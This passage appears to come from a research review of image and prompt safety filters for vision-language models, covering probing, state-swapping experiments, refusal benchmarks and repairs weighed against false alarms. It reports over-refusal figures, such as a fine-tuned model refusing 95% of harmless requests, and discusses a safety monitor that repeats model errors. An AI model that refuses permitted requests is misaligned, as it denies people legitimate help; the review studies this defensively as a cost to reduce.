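When a filter and its encoder both fail, the encoder isn't necessarily the cause. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment with a fixed encoder in which averaging all the patches worked badly in cluttered scenes, while a method that first selected the relevant patches recovered which colour went with which shape.

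The probe also has to use exactly the features that the filter gets, because spatial information can be easier to find in some layers than in others. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that image encoders capture little about how objects are arranged. But in *Sophon* (2026), linear probes on CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 all reached about 85% accuracy on spatial direction. For SigLIP and DINOv2, the information was concentrated in the middle layers, so a filter that uses only the final embedding may not have access to it.

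A successful probe needs checking as well. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) recommends comparing probe accuracy with a control task. One control gives the items arbitrary labels, and a probe that learns those too may be memorising. In vision-language models, researchers should also remove the picture and confirm that the probe fails.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) developed a way to account for a probe's errors. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the model's internal representation of the picture supported the right one. It did in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

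The probe sometimes detects evidence that isn't there, which would make these figures too high. To allow for this, the researchers also ran it on pictures altered to make the evidence harder to see. Their lower bound is

share encoded but unused ≥ 1 − (share with no evidence found) / (share with no evidence found after the alteration)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published lower bound on the share of errors where the evidence is present is 77.5%, which implies that the probe found none in about 69% of the errors after the alteration. If the probe detects missing evidence only 69% of the time, up to 0.156/0.69, or about 22.5%, of the errors could lack it. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

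So most of these errors seem to arise after the picture is encoded. But the probe had an advantage over the models, because the researchers gave it the object's location. A model has to find the traffic light before it can report its colour, and finding it is a large part of the binding problem.

Information can also be present without affecting the answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that the middle layers of three models contained the visual evidence for the right answer, but that this evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. A probe alone therefore can't show whether a filter uses the information the probe finds.

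### Exchanging internal states

Researchers can find out what a model uses by copying part of its internal state from one input to another and checking whether the verdict changes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built SSU-Bench for this purpose, with 57 pairs that differ by one word in the question and 60 that differ in the picture.

They told three vision-language models to classify each combination as safe or unsafe. Then they ran both members of a pair and copied the state at one position and one layer from the safe run into the unsafe run. They measured the effect as

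recovery = (P after copying − P unsafe run) / (P safe run − P unsafe run)

where P is the model's probability for "safe". If P is 0.9 in the safe run and 0.1 in the unsafe one, and copying raises the latter to 0.7, recovery is 0.6/0.8 = 75%.

In the early layers, copying the state of the changed word gave almost full recovery, while copying the state at the final position, from which the model predicts its answer, did almost nothing. In later layers, this reversed. Copying the state of the changed region of a picture followed the same pattern, though recovery there was usually incomplete. The switch could be abrupt, as in Gemma, where recovery from the final position for the picture pairs jumped from 39% to 90% between one layer and the next.

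| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs with both right (of 57) | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| Picture pairs with both right (of 60) | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Layer where final-position recovery passes 50%, picture pairs | 44 of 64 | 18 of 28 | 26 of 48 |
| AUC for the model's own verdict, picture pairs | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| AUC for the correct label, picture pairs | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

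The AUC rows come from a linear readout of the final position. The researchers built it from the average difference between safe and unsafe examples, using the correct labels. Its AUC was still higher for the model's own verdict than for the correct label, including on the question pairs (0.98 to 1.00 versus 0.84 to 0.94). A monitor based on this readout would probably repeat many of the model's mistakes, though a correct judgment might still exist elsewhere in the network.

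All three models did worse when the picture changed than when the question did. InternVL got 15 of 60 picture pairs right, no more than random guessing would. But the two sets use different pictures and instructions, so the gap could have causes other than a weakness in the image encoders.

The study has further limits as a test of inheritance. The researchers copied states only for pairs that the model already got right, which left 15 to 36 pairs for each model and set. All but 14 of the picture pairs contain unintended differences. Successful copying shows only that a state can influence the verdict, not that the state is necessary. All the copying took place in the language model, after the image encoder had finished.

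An inheritance test would start with pairs that the filter gets wrong. Researchers could replace the encoder's output for the child and the glass with its output for a clearer photograph of the same arrangement. If the verdict became correct, that would suggest the rest of the filter can use good features, so the encoder's output was probably the problem. If the verdict stayed wrong, the fault would more likely be in the rest of the filter.

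For a linear classifier on a single embedding, the calculation is simple. The difference between its scores for two swapped scenes is

score difference = w · (e₁ − e₂)

where w is the list of classifier weights and e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings. Say the embeddings are (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8, −0.2), so that only the last number records the binding. Weights of (1, 1, 0) give both scenes a score of 1.6, while weights of (1, 1, 2) give 2.0 and 1.2. The encoder is the same in both cases, and only the second classifier uses what it provides.

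### When the verdict follows the text

A model may also detect the harm in a picture and still not refuse the request. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 472 harmful intents. It combined three kinds of request with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmful picture and a picture of harmful text. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

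| | Harmful request, no picture | Harmful request, harmful picture | Unrelated harmless request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, picture of harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 79.2% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

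The researchers conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. The low refusal rates for unrelated harmless requests support this only weakly, because answering such a request may be reasonable whatever the picture shows. The neutral request is a better test because it asks for the steps of the activity in the picture. Qwen and Gemma refused it nearly 90% of the time, so the picture clearly can affect refusal.

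Comparing the last two columns is the most useful way to attribute the failure. Both kinds of picture pass through the same image encoder, yet all ten models refused more often when the picture contained written words. The encoder can therefore deliver enough information to trigger a refusal. With an ordinary harmful picture, the encoder may fail to capture the harm, or the language model may not have learned to refuse what it receives. The harm may also be more explicit in the written version.

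The design somewhat favours text, because the researchers chose intents that models usually refuse when they receive them as text alone. The models were also acting as assistants, not filters, and a single model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Still, the results suggest a useful control for any inheritance test on a guard that takes pictures, which is to show it the same harmful arrangement as a photograph and as a written description inside a picture. If the guard catches only the description, its rules and its knowledge of the harm are probably adequate, and the failure could come from either the encoder or the guard's training on photographs.

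## Which repairs work, and what do they cost in false alarms?

The most promising repairs train a model both to catch harmful content and to allow harmless content. Some have made vision-language models safer on composed harm with no clear rise in refusals of harmless requests. But if composed harm is rare in real traffic, most of what a filter flags will be harmless, even if its false positive rate is low. Most flagged items would therefore need a second check before anyone blocks them.

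Of the repairs described in earlier sections, fine-tuning on concept pairs and MiShield's training both raised recall, but they apparently also caused more false alarms. Removing concept pairs from a generator worked poorly, step-by-step instructions mainly helped weaker models, and the published tests of repairs to CLIP didn't involve safety filters.

### Turning a picture into a graph

A scene graph, unlike a bag of concepts, can record who has what. *USD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) detects unsafe images by converting each one into a scene graph and then classifying the graph.

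*SenBen* (Akyon and Temizel, 2026) lists the system's three components. OpenSeeD locates and labels objects, then BLIP processes the result, presumably to add attributes and actions. The language model BERT makes the final classification. The graph consists of triples such as child–holds–wine, along with the objects' attributes, so a classifier that uses whole triples can distinguish the scenes with the swapped glasses.

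USD's F1 scores were on average 95.52% higher than those of the other methods in its tests, or roughly twice as high. The increase must be relative, because F1 can't exceed 1 and an absolute increase of that size would put the other methods' average below 0.05. USD can also find and edit the unsafe part of a picture. Its edits removed 95% of the harmful content while preserving 76.34% of "image consistency". Editing makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user gets an altered picture instead of none.

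If the first steps leave the glass in the child's hand out of the graph, the classifier has nothing to flag. They can also add a danger that isn't there, which may cause a false alarm. *VSG-Safe*, the video system from some of the same researchers, sometimes mistook a remote control pointed at a person for a gun.

The video study also measured how much the classifier depends on each part of the graph:

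| Graph given to the classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 98.22% | 96.82% |
| Automatically extracted graph | 96.74% | 95.80% |
| Extracted graph without attributes | 79.82% | 56.45% |
| Extracted graph without relations | 60.83% | 35.28% |

Automatic extraction lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, but the researchers had adapted their extractor to AI-generated video. The adapted extractor correctly extracted 94% to 99% of the objects, attributes and relations, compared with 41% to 43% for existing tools.

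These errors compound, because a triple needs two correct objects and a correct relation. If the errors are independent, the adapted extractor would get a whole triple right about 84% of the time (0.939² × 0.956), and the existing tools about 8% of the time (0.429² × 0.412). VSG-Safe's F1 score also varied with the videos, from 97.62% on the researchers' own collection to 78.45% on an older one with short and often blurry clips.

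Film scenes seem to be harder still. Akyon and Temizel trained a compact model to produce graphs of sensitive content and tested it on 2,000 film frames. Its recall was about 41%, averaged over content labels, objects, attributes and relations, yet it beat every other vision-language model they tested except Google's Gemini models. Platforms with different rules could use the same graph without retraining the model, they point out, but each platform would still need to know which combinations are harmful.

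A scene graph can also help a model that already receives the video. When the VSG-Safe researchers gave scene graphs to Qwen-VL, it classified 40 of 42 difficult videos correctly, up from 18 without them. They had chosen videos on which such models did badly, so the gain on ordinary videos would probably be much smaller.

### Pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a prompt filter whose main repair is in its training data. The developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and had language models generate prompts for them. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart on the same topic that shares as much of its vocabulary as possible. For example, "accelerant" and "ignition point" appear both in requests about committing arson and in questions about investigating it.

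The finished collection has 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35% are harmful. Another 48% are harmless prompts close to a policy boundary, like the question about investigating arson. The remaining 17% are everyday requests, included because a guard can also learn to flag ordinary text with unusual formatting or an aggressive tone.

For an early version of the guard, the developers translated only the harmful prompt in each pair into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless prompts too.

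The smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9% across seven prompt benchmarks, higher than open guards with up to 27 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. A version with 4 billion parameters had an F1 score of 92.0% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts.

These results are good, but they may somewhat overstate HaloGuard's performance, because four of the seven benchmarks come from collections whose training portions also supplied example phrasing for its data. The developers did exclude the test portions. The overall scores don't show how much the pairs contributed, and the benchmarks don't measure composed harm separately. Training on the pairs is also unlikely to teach binding, since they differ in intent rather than in who has what.

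### Training a model to judge the combination

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, trained Qwen3-VL to judge a picture, its accompanying text and the combination before it answers. They used about 3,000 image-text pairs with labels from GPT-5. For each pair, the model writes eight answers, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

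reward = 0.5 · (label score) + 0.5 · (behaviour score)

The label score is zero if the model misjudges the combination. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 if the model judges the picture correctly and 0.25 if it judges the text correctly. The behaviour score is 1 if the model judges the combination correctly and then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

Suppose a photograph of a rooftop comes with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. A model gets a reward of 1 if it judges each part safe and the combination unsafe, and then refuses. If it calls the combination safe, it gets 0, even if it judged both parts correctly. It also gets 0 for calling a harmless combination unsafe, so it can't raise its reward by refusing everything.

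Rong and colleagues compared the result with three other repairs. VLGuard fine-tunes the model on safety examples, Think-in-Safety fine-tunes it on written safety reasoning, and ECSO converts the picture to text without any training. The researchers used SIUO, with its harmless pictures and texts, and MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. The table covers the 8-billion-parameter version.

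| | SIUO safety score (of 100) | MOSSBench requests refused | General ability (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 90.5 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| Think-in-Safety | 88.8 | 64.0% | 52.0 |
| ECSO | 89.3 | 26.3% | 78.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 94.3 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

VLGuard gained 4 points on SIUO but refused almost every harmless request. Its general ability scores also fell sharply, partly because its answers no longer followed the required format. SafeGRPO had the largest safety gain and no measurable loss of helpfulness. The drop from 21% to 20% on MOSSBench is probably three requests, since the percentages are consistent with a test of 300.

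SafeGRPO still refuses one in five of these harmless requests. Its training may not have addressed the hardest cases, because the researchers discarded pairs that GPT-5 rated neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. The SIUO score is an average safety rating of the model's answers, so it can't be converted into a filter's recall.

### Transferring safety awareness from text to pictures

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which 98.3% of a model's answers were safe when the harmful cue was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the picture.

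A review covered 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures, half of them with safe pictures and safe texts. In 37% of the failures, the model seemed to ignore the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but raised no safety concern. Better recognition alone would therefore probably fix only a minority of these failures.

Their repair leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a vector to its internal state. The starting point is

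v = (average state for harmful text that the model refuses) − (average state for risky image-text pairs that it answers)

The method calculates a vector at many layers and measures how much each one increases the model's tendency to refuse risky and harmless inputs. It selects the vector with the largest difference between the two increases. For example, a vector that raises a refusal score by 4 on risky pairs and 1 on harmless ones is chosen over one that raises it by 6 and 5, because the difference is 3 instead of 1. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the vector at layer 16, just before the layers most directly involved in refusal, was particularly selective. The method then adjusts the chosen vector to keep its effect on risky inputs and reduce its effect on harmless ones.

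The paper reports that the method significantly improves safety and preserves usefulness. Its usefulness benchmarks, MM-Vet, MME and L-Bench, measure general ability. A model could do well on them and still refuse harmless requests that look suspicious more often, so a test like MOSSBench would be better evidence about false alarms.

### Will a filter that looks for hidden harm find it everywhere?

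A filter trained to look for hidden combinations may also flag harmless content. VLGuard and Think-in-Safety both made the model refuse far more of MOSSBench's harmless requests, which supports this concern.

Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, tested the problem more directly. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B different descriptions of what a user might intend, without retraining it. Existing descriptions from a safety dataset sometimes contained invented motives or worst-case assumptions. Their own descriptions covered the visible evidence, plausible harmless explanations and any remaining uncertainty.

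| Description given to the model | Answers that began with a refusal | Answers both safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Existing description | 45.0% | 11.7% |
| Evidence-based description | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| Evidence-based description of a different request | 17.1% | 23.3% |

The existing descriptions more than tripled refusals without producing more answers that were both safe and helpful. The evidence-based ones left refusals almost unchanged and improved the answers, but only when the descriptions matched the request. The figures in the last column are all consistent with a sample of 60 answers. If that was the sample size, the fall from 25.0% to 11.7% is a change from 15 answers to 7. The evidence for the rise in refusals is much stronger.

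Deng and colleagues then used the evidence-based descriptions to train a model to work without them. During training, one copy of the model has access to the description and guides a second copy that receives only the picture and the request. After training on 1,447 examples, the share of safe and helpful answers on two benchmarks of implicit risk rose from 43.9% to 53.5%.

These results suggest that over-refusal depends heavily on how developers train a model to look for hidden harm, and isn't inevitable. But the evidence is weaker for filters than for assistants, because an assistant can answer an ambiguous request with a warning or a safer suggestion, while an ordinary filter has to pass it or block it.

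### How often would an alarm be right?

A filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, falls when harm is rare. If a share π of images is harmful, and the filter has recall R and false positive rate F, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Suppose one image in 1,000 contains composed harm. The table applies the rates derived from the TwoHamsters test to a million requests for one image each. Q16 checks the image and NSFW-T checks the prompt.

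| | Q16 | NSFW-T |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 53% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 1.2% | 35% |
| Harmful, flagged | 530 | 830 |
| Harmful, passed | 470 | 170 |
| Harmless, flagged | 11,988 | 349,650 |
| Alarms that are right | 4.2% | 0.24% |

Q16 would raise about 23 false alarms for every harmful image it caught, and NSFW-T about 421. NSFW-T would catch 300 more harmful images than Q16 but raise more than 337,000 extra false alarms. For half of Q16's alarms to be right at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

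The 4.2% precision is uncertain. Q16's false positive rate probably comes from about six false alarms on 500 safe pictures. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%, which puts the precision between 2% and 11%. The safe test pictures may also differ from ordinary traffic, and nobody has established that one image in 1,000 is the right figure for how many are unsafe.

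Blocking every image that Q16 flags would make sense only if an operator considered missing a harmful image at least 23 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. For NSFW-T, the ratio would have to be at least 421. An operator might accept Q16's ratio for the most serious kinds of harm, but using NSFW-T this way would block about a third of all requests, which few general-purpose services could tolerate.

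A second check changes these numbers a lot. Suppose a slower model reviews only the flagged items, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, and the second model might do worse in practice, since the first filter's false alarms are likely to be difficult to classify.

| After the second check | Q16 first | NSFW-T first |
|---|---|---|
| Images the slower model reviews | 12,518 | 350,480 |
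| Harmful, still flagged | 477 | 747 |
| Harmless, still flagged | 599 | 17,483 |
| Alarms that are right | 44% | 4.1% |
| Human review at 30 seconds each | 9 hours | 152 hours |

Without the slower model, people would need about 104 hours to review Q16's alarms and 2,900 hours to review NSFW-T's. The slower model reduces Q16's alarms to a number people can manage, but more than half of those left are still wrong, so automatic blocking would remain hard to justify for most kinds of harm.

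An operator can also handle alarms differently depending on their scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests automatically blocking a request flagged with high confidence as seeking help with a cyberattack, and sending a less certain flag for regulated advice to a larger model or a person. Before automatically blocking composed harm, an operator would need evidence that the highest-scoring alarms are much more reliable than the average alarm.

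A second check can't catch the 470 harmful images that Q16 passes, because the slower model never receives them. But since an alarm now only triggers a review, the operator can lower the first filter's threshold to raise recall and accept more false alarms, as long as the slower model can handle all the flagged images.
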